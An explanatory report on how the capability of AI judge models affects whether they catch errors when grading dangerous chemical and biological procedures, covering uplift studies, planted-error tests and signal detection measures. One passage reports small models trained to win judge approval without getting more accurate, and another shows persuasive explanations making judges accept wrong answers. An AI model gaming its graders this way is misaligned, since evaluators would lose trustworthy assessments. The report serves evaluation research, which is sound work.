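# How the capability of a judge model affects error detection in evaluations of dangerous technical content

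## How AI models grade dangerous technical answers

AI developers and government institutes test whether a new model could help someone carry out a dangerous chemical or biological procedure. In one type of test, the model writes instructions for a technical task, and a second language model, the judge (sometimes called an autograder), grades them. The judge works much faster than a chemist or biologist could, so evaluators can test every new model this way. However, the result depends on which technical errors the judge can recognise.

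Governments and companies act on the results of these evaluations. The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and several developers have committed to risk thresholds based on evaluations, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues describe in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

### Uplift and how to measure it

Evaluators would most like to know uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with the AI model than with the means they already had. Suppose that 10 people in 100 succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 25 in 100 succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is then 15 percentage points. Some evaluators divide instead of subtracting and would report a factor of 2.5. Ratios can be hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at a trial by the developer Anthropic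 in which people with only the internet scored 25%. The threshold for concern was five times that, or 125%, which makes sense only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale.

The means people already had also change over time. Search engines now build AI into their results, so a control group with ordinary internet access may get AI help without looking for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these evaluations, mentions studies that limit the control group to the kind of online resources available in 2023. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded from its pilot that uplift is not well defined and is therefore hard to measure.

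The direct way to measure how much an AI model helps people with a dangerous technical task is a human uplift study. One group gets the model, a control group gets only the internet, and both work on the same task for the same time, which can be weeks. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call this the gold standard in *Long-Form Tasks*, a methods report from the UK AI Security Institute.

These studies are slow and expensive, which limits their size. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run them and discussed 16 studies, six of them on biology. The smallest had under 20 participants, the largest nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. With the invented success rates from above, a study of 110 people in two equal groups would measure an uplift of 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 29 points. That range is too wide for a government to know whether the uplift is small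 or large.

The cost of an uplift study also recurs with each new model because, as one of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues, repeating the study requires new participants, while repeating a set of test questions does not. Another had seen a provider update the model while the team was still preparing its study, after which the model refused more requests. For the most dangerous procedures, researchers can't use the real task, so they substitute a harmless one and hope it is similar enough.

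### Short-answer tests and long-form tasks

Short-answer tests are among the easiest to run. The model picks an option or writes a brief reply, and a program or a judge checks it against an answer key. In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the published reports of eight developers and found that automatically graded questions of this sort made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. By then, most of the public question sets were no longer useful for telling strong models apart, because scores were close to the maximum.

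Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on such questions probably can't help anyone much, but that a high score is ambiguous. In one widely used set, for example, the test-writers put an error into a published laboratory protocol and ask the model to find it. It is unclear how closely those artificial errors resemble the ones people make, and a person who wanted the protocol could look up the correct version. Pencharz and colleagues' more basic complaint is that knowing facts is only part of helping. Someone who guides a beginner through an experiment also has to choose a method, put the steps in order and see how one choice limits the next, and short questions don't test those skills.

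A long-form task, which asks for complete step-by-step instructions instead of a short answer, falls between the two. In the institute's published example, the model has to explain how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. A good solution puts the new gene into the chloroplasts, small compartments in plant cells with their own DNA. Petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother plant, so pollen does not spread the change. Pencharz and colleagues expect a high-quality answer to run to more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 300 for a short-answer item. They expect a human expert to need several hours to produce a perfect answer.

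The format is both realistic and hard to grade because it has no single correct answer. Biologists have often published several protocols for the same job, and an expert chooses among them based on experience, cost and available equipment. In a cybersecurity test, the model can prove that it broke into a system by returning a hidden string of characters, which a simple program can check. No such program exists for the petunia instructions, so a person or a model has to read them and decide whether they would work.

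Grading a written plan also doesn't test laboratory work. Pencharz and colleagues say they do not know whether long-form tasks predict how much a model helps in a laboratory, where experiments go wrong and people have to find out why. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed found paper-only tasks highly dubious as a stand-in for realistic threats. The case for long-form tasks is that they come closer than short answers to measuring how much a model would help in practice, and are cheap enough to run on each new model.

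### From task to score

The evaluator first gives the model a short, high-level task description, like one a user might write. The evaluator may accept the model's first answer or ask for a revision, and may let the model search the web or give it relevant papers.

The judge receives the answer and a scoring rule, of which there are a few main types. A keyword rubric lists technical terms and values and gives one point for each that appears in the answer. In a staged rubric, each score requires everything the lower scores require. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same task and decides which is better, either overall or criterion by criterion, as in one of the judge prompts in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026). The choice of rule can greatly affect error detection. In the measurement tests of *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026),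 a method that compares answers with fixed examples caught nearly five times as many mistakes as a keyword rubric did.

The next step is to repeat the grading, because the same judge may grade the same answer differently on a second reading. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and responses and found that ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. To reduce the variation, the UK institute runs the judge ten times on each answer and reports the median. This doesn't correct errors caused by gaps in the judge's knowledge. A judge that lacks the knowledge to identify step 7 as wrong will most likely miss the error in all ten runs, and the median will reflect the same mistake.

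In the last step, answers graded 5 or above on the institute's scale of 0 to 10 count as feasible. An answer below 5 lacks something fundamental and would not work as it stands. Human experts then regrade a small random sample of the feasible answers, and in the petunia task they lowered most of the grades they checked.

Readers learn little from a final score unless they know how the evaluator produced it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the judge model and any changes they made to it, show an example of its instructions, and state how many times it graded each answer and how they combined the grades. They also want to know whether anyone compared the judge with human graders or another judge. They ask about the judge model because its abilities affect the accuracy of the grades.

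### Why one wrong step matters

A critical error is a mistake that by itself makes a procedure fail. In the petunia task, putting the gene into the cell nucleus instead of the chloroplast is a critical error because pollen could then carry the modification to other plants, which the task was meant to prevent. Good advice elsewhere in the answer does not make up for it. Advising a slightly larger flowerpot than necessary is also a mistake, but not a critical one, because the plant will still live. Omissions can also be critical. In the sample grading instructions that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their standard, a step gets no credit if it contains a critical error or lacks the detail a person would need to carry it out.

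Suppose a procedure has 20 critical steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The procedure works only if all 20 steps are right, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, but the proportion of steps it gets right would average about 95%.

| Probability that each step is right (and average score) | Probability that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
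| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The average rises by 9 points from the top row to the bottom, while the chance of a working procedure rises by about 70 points. Two models with almost the same average can therefore differ greatly in what they let a person do.

An average of 95% over 20 steps implies a 36% success rate only if errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. Pencharz and colleagues also make it when they suggest multiplying the success probabilities of sub-tasks to get the probability for the whole. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that has misunderstood the method is likely to get several steps wrong together. Without independence, the same average is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 95%. A model that writes 95 perfect answers in 100 and gets every step wrong in the other 5 averages 95% over steps, and 95% of its procedures work. A model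 that makes exactly one critical error in every 20-step answer has the same average, but none of its procedures work.

A second reason to treat the 36% with some care is that a person following the instructions may notice that something has gone wrong and correct it, which raises the chance of success. How often this happens depends on how skilled the person is, and the evaluations described here focus most on people with little skill.

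In the example, the judge has to find one bad step among many good ones. If it accepts the nineteen correct steps but misses the error in the twentieth, it misjudges the procedure as a whole even though it graded 95% of the steps correctly.

### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A judge can pass a procedure that would not work or fail one that would. Pencharz and colleagues saw reasons for both errors in their own judge. It sometimes credited an answer with information that wasn't in it, and it would give a low score to a valid method missing from the rubric.

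Two rates describe how often each mistake happens. The true acceptance rate is the share of working procedures that the judge passes, and the false acceptance rate is the share of failing procedures that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from medical testing, in which the true acceptance rate is the judge's sensitivity and the false acceptance rate is one minus its specificity. A perfect judge has a true acceptance rate of 1 and a false acceptance rate of 0. Both rates are necessary because a judge that passes everything also has a true acceptance rate of 1, even though its verdicts carry no information.

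In their main illustration, Lee and colleagues give the judge a true acceptance rate of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.3. If this judge grades 100 procedures, of which 20 would work, it passes 18 of those 20 and 24 of the 80 that would fail. The evaluator sees 42 passes where there should be 20, and more than half of those 42 procedures would not work.

Making the judge stricter can lead it to reject correct procedures, because its errors compound across steps too. Suppose the judge checks each of 20 steps separately, fails the procedure if it objects to any of them, and wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps. If these errors are independent, it passes a correct procedure with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and rejects about one correct procedure in three.

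A judge that passes too many wrong answers can lead a developer to restrict a model that would not have helped anyone do harm, and one that fails too many correct answers can lead a developer to release a model that would have. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and other outsiders need well-documented evaluations to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution.

How often a judge makes either mistake depends partly on the information it is given. A judge with a correct answer can check a response against it. In reference-free judging, the judge has no correct answer and relies on what it learned in training. *SAGE* (2025) identifies this as the reason such judges are often unreliable on questions of fact, since detailed instructions direct the judge's attention but do not supply the facts. Long-form tasks make reference-free judging more likely because no single answer can serve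 as the key. A rubric written by experts supplies some of the missing facts, but it covers only the methods and mistakes its writers thought of, and listing every valid approach takes experts a great deal of time. If the rubric does not cover an error, such as the wrong solvent in step 12, the judge can catch it only if it knows or can work out that the solvent is wrong.

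## How a judge's capability changes the errors it finds

Evaluators can test which errors a judge recognises by putting known errors into an answer and measuring the share the judge marks down, called its mistake recall. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa and colleagues ran this test with four judge models and a keyword rubric. The answers dealt with dangerous chemical tasks, so the test is close to what a judge does in an uplift evaluation.

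### The planted-error test

Kaunismaa and colleagues started with high-quality answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with no other role in the evaluation, think of technical mistakes, such as a wrong quantity, an unsuitable solvent or two steps in the wrong order, and rewrite each answer to include them. They told it to change nothing else and to make the mistakes blend in.

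The mistakes varied in how obvious they were, on a scale from 1 (most obvious) to 10. For example, the instructions describe raising a temperature from 100 °C to 250 °C as a level 1 mistake and raising it to 105 °C as a level 10 mistake. The researchers used only levels 1 to 6 because at higher levels GPT-4.1 often made changes so slight that they were arguably not errors.

Each judge then compared the altered answer with a separate answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, subgoal by subgoal, and explained in writing which of the two handled each technical detail better. Finally, a language model compared the explanation with the list of planted mistakes and sorted each mistake by whether the judge had identified it, noticed the unusual value but decided it was acceptable, preferred the wrong value to the right one, or not mentioned it. Judges earned credit only for addressing the specific error, not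 for a general complaint about the answer.

Across all levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, caught 50.9% of the mistakes and lowered the score for them. At level 1 it caught 72.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 34.3% overall, and the other two judges, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, caught fewer. The keyword rubric caught 10.5%. All four judges did the same task, so the difference of almost 17 points between the best two comes from the models.

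Even the best judge missed more than a quarter of the level 1 mistakes, which GPT-4.1 was instructed to make "very obvious and somewhat absurd". The judges also had an advantage over a judge grading one answer on its own, because the second answer could show them a different value for the altered detail.

As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked down only about a third of GPT-4.1's changes, which is surprising because Claude had written the original answers. A model can evidently produce a suitable value when it writes a procedure and still fail to mark down a wrong one when it reads it.

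We can use these rates to estimate how often a judge would fail a whole procedure, assuming that it fails a procedure as soon as it finds one critical error and that it finds each error independently with a probability equal to its recall.

| Grader | Chance of missing the error if there is one | Chance of missing all errors if there are three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 28% |
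| Keyword rubric | 90% | 72% |

A judge has many chances to reject a procedure with many errors. Procedures that are nearly right are the hardest to grade, and better models write more of them. A judge that was good enough for last year's model may therefore pass a larger share of the failing procedures that this year's model writes. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, since a judge that doesn't understand a method is likely to miss several errors in it together.

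### Consistency and accuracy

Kaunismaa and colleagues also tested how consistent each judge was across runs. They gave the judge the same two answers several times and had a language model match the points from each run with those from the others. At the standard setting, 81% of Llama 4 Maverick's points agreed with its other runs, compared with 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked for two and a half times as many points, Gemini's agreement rose to 81% and Llama's fell to 73%.

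The idea behind this test is that claims a model makes up tend to vary from run to run, so a claim that recurs is less likely to be made up. That seems reasonable for the claims a judge makes, but a judge that misses the same error in every run makes no claim about it, so its consistency score stays high. A false belief the judge learned in training will also recur in every run.

Llama 4 Maverick was the most consistent judge at the standard setting, but it caught less than 34.3% of the planted mistakes. It also did badly on BioLP-bench, a separate test of whether a model can find the mistake that would make a biological protocol fail while ignoring harmless changes. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives its score as 15.9%, against 25.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The task is hard for people too, with human experts scoring 38.4% according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework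 in Practice* (2025).

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same combination in two small judges, whose grades were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a panel of human raters.

A judge's consistency also depends on how close the answers are in quality. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared an answer by the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B with one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76% of its points agreed across runs. When both answers came from Claude, agreement fell to about 60%. An evaluator who tests a judge only on pairs of very unequal answers will therefore overestimate its consistency on close cases.

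Running the judge repeatedly can still help if it finds different errors in different runs and the evaluator collects them all. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested this on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight runs, two checking methods had each missed about 40% of the known errors, and they had flagged several supposed errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. Taking the median grade would catch even fewer errors, because the median hardly changes if the judge finds a fatal error in only two of ten runs.

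### Acceptance rates by judge size

The planted-error test compares four models that differ in many ways at once. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares judges of different sizes from the same model family on school arithmetic problems. Each problem has a known answer, so Wang could measure how often a judge passed right and wrong solutions.

Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), each solved 256 word problems eight times. The judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final result was right. Wang scored each solution by how strongly the judge preferred "yes" to "no", and set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of the right solutions. Fixing this true acceptance rate meant that no judge could lower its false acceptance rate simply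 by rejecting more solutions.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Wrong solutions by the 0.5B model that it passed | Wrong solutions by the 1.5B model that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 45% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 27% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 16% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 45% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 28% | not tested |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 27% | not tested |

Within the Qwen family, each larger judge passed far fewer wrong solutions, but across families size did not reliably predict how well a judge caught errors. The 3B Llama judge passed as many of the 0.5B model's wrong solutions as the Qwen judge half its size, and the 8B Llama judge did about as well as the 3B Qwen judge.

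Suppose 22 of 100 solutions are right, about what the 0.5B model achieved early in its training. Each judge passes about 18 of the 22. The smallest Qwen judge also passes 35 wrong solutions, so only a third of what it accepts is right. The largest passes 13 wrong solutions, so 58% of what it accepts is right.

Every judge that Wang tested on both models passed more wrong solutions from the larger model. The larger model's mistakes may have been more convincing, or it may have made them on harder problems, where the judge was also more likely to go wrong. In either case, a false acceptance rate measured on a weak model's answers is likely to be lower than the rate on a stronger model's answers.

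When Wang then trained the small models to produce answers the judges would accept, the judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. All these judges are tiny by 2026 standards, and a word problem is much shorter than a laboratory protocol. The exact rates will not carry over to frontier judges, but the study isolates the effect of size better than a comparison between unrelated models can.

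### What the judge has to know

In reference-free judging, the judge has to supply the correct value itself. Suppose an answer explains how to purify table salt by dissolving it in hot water, letting the solution cool and collecting the crystals. This method works well for alum, which is much more soluble in hot water than in cold. Table salt is almost equally soluble in both, so very few crystals form as the solution cools. The wording of the answer contains no sign of this error, so a judge that hasn't learned how the solubility of salt changes with temperature has no basis for marking the answer wrong.

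*No Free Labels*, a 2025 paper, tested this dependence on knowledge directly. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the researchers collected 1,200 model responses with human correctness labels and introduced a new set of finance questions. Judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a high-quality answer written by a person greatly improved their agreement with the human labels.

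Judges can differ in accuracy even when they are given the right answer. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used reference answers to grade 330 responses as correct, incomplete or incorrect. On a lenient measure that also counted "incomplete" as a match, they agreed with the human grades about equally often (84.4% for Llama and 83.9% for Claude). On the strict measure, Claude agreed 68.7% of the time and Llama only 54.2%. The weaker judge could apparently tell whether a response was on the right track but was worse at recognising when it lacked something. This weakness is serious when judging procedures, because a single omission can be critical.

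The knowledge problem is worst for the newest models, because the model that wrote the answer may know more than the judge. Evaluators can try to correct the judge's errors statistically by having experts grade a small sample and using the differences between the experts' grades and the judge's to adjust the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of expert grades needed to less than half of what evaluators would need without a judge.

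### A smaller judge that did better

A judge's general capability only roughly predicts how well it handles a particular task. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) asked each judge to solve four short programming tasks, three times each, and checked the solutions with hidden tests. One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. The frontier judge, Claude Opus 4.8, solved it in one of its three attempts, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer, solved it in all three.

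Gozel also had the two judges grade solutions by a third model, Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote 96 in each run, in 12 rounds of eight. After each round, the two highest-scoring solutions became the starting point for the next. Half the score came from the judge and half from tests visible during the search. Gozel counted the solutions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. There were 90 and 93 in the two runs with the frontier judge, and 4 with the smaller judge.

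The winning solution under the frontier judge, Opus, wrongly merged intervals that had a gap between them, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. Opus found the faulty line and described correctly what it did, but misunderstood what the task required and gave the line as a reason for a perfect score. When Opus tried to solve the task itself, its programs contained versions of the same misunderstanding.

Each judge attempted the interval task only three times. If the two were equally good at it and succeeded four times in total, Haiku would succeed in all three of its attempts one time in five by chance. The difference in grading is much larger, but the 96 solutions in a run build on each other, so they are not 96 independent trials. Gozel also ran the smaller judge only once in this setting, and is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The result shows that a stronger model can be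 the worse judge of a given task, but not how often that happens.

Gozel mainly studied a possible remedy, commit-first judging, in which the judge commits to its own answer before it sees the candidate solution and accepts only solutions that match. On the interval task, this reduced the number of bad solutions with high scores from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs. On another task, which involved reading written durations, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Neither judge had solved that task in any of its three attempts, so the frontier judge was comparing each solution with its own wrong answer.

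The frontier judge's success on the interval task may have involved some luck. It committed to a correct answer in the run Gozel recorded, but the same model had solved the task in only one of three separate attempts. In another run, it might have committed to a wrong answer on this task too.

A judge can miss errors that it has the knowledge to find, and commit-first judging helps explain why. Gozel cites measurements by Zhou (2026) in which a judge passed 71.9% of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step with the candidate answer in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had a similar problem in the planted-error test, where it often failed to object to changes in its own procedures.

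Evaluators could borrow Gozel's preliminary check and ask the judge to do the task before trusting it to grade. The check cost about 15 pence for the frontier judge and 3 pence for the smaller one. It would cost more for laboratory procedures, because an expert would have to assess the judge's attempts. Asking about single steps, such as which solvent suits a given reaction, could keep that work manageable.

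### When checking is easier than solving

A judge can sometimes check an answer it couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone shown 89 × 97 can confirm the answer by multiplying. If grading procedures were like this, a judge could safely grade a model more capable than itself.

A judge can find some errors in a procedure using only the text. For example, it can add up quantities, or notice that step 9 uses a liquid discarded in step 4. But checking whether step 6 gives the right temperature requires knowing the answer or working it out from chemistry.

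*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) compared two ways of checking reports of scientific results. A simple program that traced each number back to its source caught every case where a report disagreed with its data files, but it could not detect a result that was wrong in the same way in both. A language model flagged 23 of 25 such results and gave a sound reason for 21 of them.

A judge can miss errors that are visible in the text. In one of Wang's examples, a solution correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best in that study, accepted the solution, although it only had to add three numbers to find the error.

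Larger models have trouble with these errors too. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put one error into each of 2,000 biological protocols, 500 for each of four error types, and asked models to classify each error and repair it. The table shows the lowest and highest share of correct classifications among seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

| Planted error | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
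|---|---|---|---|
| Missing critical step | 65% | 80% | 14 points |
| Wrong parameter or reagent | 45% | 79% | 34 points |
| Two steps that contradict each other | 38% | 54% | 16 points |
| Instruction too vague to follow | 27% | 48% | 22 points |

The models differed most on wrong parameters and reagents, where outside knowledge matters most. This fits the idea that a more capable judge does better partly because it knows more correct values. Contradictions between steps, which a careful reader could find without knowing any biology, were harder even for the best model. To notice them, a model has to connect two distant passages, each of which may look fine by itself.

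Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a model that detected a contradiction but labeled it a wrong parameter got no credit for identifying the type. The repair scores are closer together. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 out of 100 for repairing wrong parameters and reagents and 56 for contradictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on contradictions.

Checking a long procedure can be hard for a judge model because it requires knowledge to catch wrong values and sustained attention to catch contradictions. A model may be stronger in one than in the other, so an evaluator who knows only the judge's overall recall can't tell which errors it is likely to miss.

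### Newer judges and false alarms

The judges in the planted-error test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well find more errors. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on 2,649 short biological protocols, about half of which contained a planted error. Unlike Kaunismaa and colleagues, they also measured false alarms, in which a model flagged a sound protocol.

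| Model | Faulty protocols that it flagged | Sound protocols that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest recall of the general-purpose models in this comparison, but as a judge it would pass only 50% of the sound protocols, along with 24% of the faulty ones. Qwen3.8-flash-next would pass 90% of the sound protocols and 49% of the faulty ones. Which is the better judge depends on what share of the protocols are sound and on whether it is worse to pass a faulty protocol or reject a sound one.

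*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* points out that a judge can reach any level of recall by objecting more often. An extreme example is a medical-reasoning checker, built by other researchers, that Shao and colleagues adapted to the protocol format. It flagged 99.9% of the faulty protocols and 99.8% of the sound ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling the two apart despite its nearly perfect recall.

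The same caution applies to the 50.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kaunismaa and colleagues' recall figures count the planted mistakes that a judge caught, but not the correct details that it wrongly criticised. Some of Gemini's lead over the other judges could therefore come from criticising more readily. The lead is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but recall alone can't show how much it explains.

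BioPRM, in the last row, is Shao and colleagues' own checker. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to write protocols and trained it further on more than 22,000 examples of sound and faulty protocols. BioPRM flagged 80% of the faulty protocols with few false alarms, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 9%. Specialised training can evidently make a small model better at finding errors than much larger general-purpose models, at least when the errors are like those in its training data.

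BioPRM may not perform as well on long-form answers. The test protocols had between four and five steps on average, and at most seven. Language models helped create the errors in both the training and the test data, so BioPRM may have learned to recognise the kinds of errors they typically introduce. It was also much weaker on steps that depended on a condition no earlier step had established, finding only 49% of them, and long procedures have more steps that depend on earlier ones.

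False alarms are hard to count when the text is long and nobody knows all its errors. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) illustrates this with SPOT, a collection of 83 scientific papers with 91 errors that their authors have acknowledged. If a model reports an error that is not on the list, SPOT counts it as a false positive, even though it may be a real mistake that nobody had noticed.

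*To Err Is Human* (2025) dealt with this using two tests. To estimate recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in versions of five of their own papers. To find out how many of the checker's objections were justified, they checked all 316 potential mistakes it had reported in 60 published papers. The second test takes expert time, which evaluators hoped to save by using a judge.

### Planted and natural errors

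Evaluators know where planted errors are, but a model that changes a sound procedure may produce different mistakes from a model that doesn't know the right method. GPT-4.1 altered single details and left the rest intact, so the wrong value often conflicted with the correct steps around it. When a model misunderstands a procedure, its errors may be consistent with each other and harder to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested models on 100 errors planted in ten papers, lists the use of planted errors as its most important limitation, because nobody knows how well the results carry over to naturally occurring errors.

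Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on this question for protocols. Besides their 2,000 planted errors, they collected 259 natural ones from protocols by teams in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Experts found these natural errors and wrote the corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the type of 50.8% of the planted errors and 43.6% of the natural ones. Its repair score was slightly higher on the natural errors, at 39.5 out of 100 compared with 35.9 on the planted ones.

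Li and colleagues also built a system around DeepSeek-V4-Pro that can consult notes on errors it has seen before. All the notes came from planted errors, yet they raised its accuracy on natural errors from 54.4% to 76.8%, so planted errors must have much in common with those people make. For uplift evaluations, it matters more whether planted errors resemble those a language model makes when it writes a procedure from scratch, which is a separate question.

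Results on finding errors in scientific papers have improved. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single call to a language model would have caught more than half of them. The best result in the original SPOT study was 21.1%, but SPOT also includes many other kinds of error, such as duplicated figures, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A proof also contains more of the information needed to check it than a laboratory protocol does.

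Protocol tests have become more demanding. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) lists several recent ones, including ProtocolQA2, which requires models to explain in their own words what is wrong with a protocol. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes another, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used and that were not available online, then introduced realistic execution errors and described how the experiment failed. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. No model that OpenAI had tested by August 2025 reached that score.

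TroubleshootingBench gives the model the result of a failed experiment, so it can reason backwards to the cause. A judge grading written instructions has no such result. It has to recognise an error before anyone has tried the procedure, without being told whether there is one.

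## Why weak judges credit steps that look plausible

A weak judge can pass a faulty procedure because it can't distinguish faulty procedures from working ones, or because it rates the procedure as doubtful but passes it anyway. Both problems raise the false acceptance rate, but an evaluator can correct only the second by raising the pass mark. In the first case, a higher pass mark mostly makes the judge reject more working procedures.

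### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights, has a separate measure for each of the two failings. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how good each procedure is and passes every procedure above a certain mark. Working procedures make a better impression on average than failing ones, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages. The criterion, written c, is the position of the pass mark relative to the midpoint between those averages.

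Both follow from the true acceptance rate H and the false acceptance rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge that passes working and failing procedures equally often has a d′ of 0. The judge is lenient if c is negative and strict if c is positive.

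The table shows two invented judges, each with its original pass mark and a stricter one.

| Judge | d′ | c | Working procedures passed | Failing procedures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| A, stricter | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| B, original | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| B, stricter | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% |

Both judges originally pass 31% of the failing procedures. Judge A is good at telling working procedures from failing ones but is lenient, so a stricter pass mark halves its false acceptances and lowers its true acceptance rate by only 9 points. Judge B is poor at telling them apart, so a pass mark strict enough to halve its false acceptances makes it reject half of all working procedures.

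These formulas also help compare the judges in Shao and colleagues' protocol test. Claude Sonnet 5 had a d′ of only about 0.7, because it flagged half of the sound protocols as well as 76% of the faulty ones. Qwen3.8-flash-next had a d′ of about 1.3 with a lenient criterion of −0.6. With a stricter pass mark, it should also catch 76% of the faulty protocols while flagging only about 27% of the sound ones. Llama 3.1 8B was both lenient and poor at telling faulty protocols from sound ones, with a criterion of −1.5 and a d′ of about 0.3. These estimates assume that each judge's impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread for sound and faulty protocols, which may not be true.

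### What a plausible explanation changes

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* to test how an explanation affects a judge. They asked 14 models whether short answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, were right. The judges saw the image but no reference answer. GPT-5.4 mini, also one of the judges, had answered the 180 main questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong.

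The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the accompanying explanation. One set of explanations gave plain justifications, another gave the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with its answers, and a third used 41 persuasion techniques. The two controls were an empty explanation that could have accompanied any answer and an explanation that belonged to a different question from the same field.

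| Explanation | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Average change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 |
| Empty | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 |
| From another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 |

All three kinds of plausible explanation made the judges more lenient, so they passed more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Average discriminability rose by only 0.04 to 0.09, and the confidence intervals included zero. Even without an explanation, the judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with average rates that correspond to a d′ of about 0.5.

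The judges passed more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. An evaluator who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were passing about 13 more wrong answers in every hundred. Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, became more accurate overall even though it rejected fewer wrong answers.

Plausible explanations led the judges to accept even some answers they had confidently rejected. Of the wrong answers they had rated "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% with a plausible explanation and 10% with an empty one.

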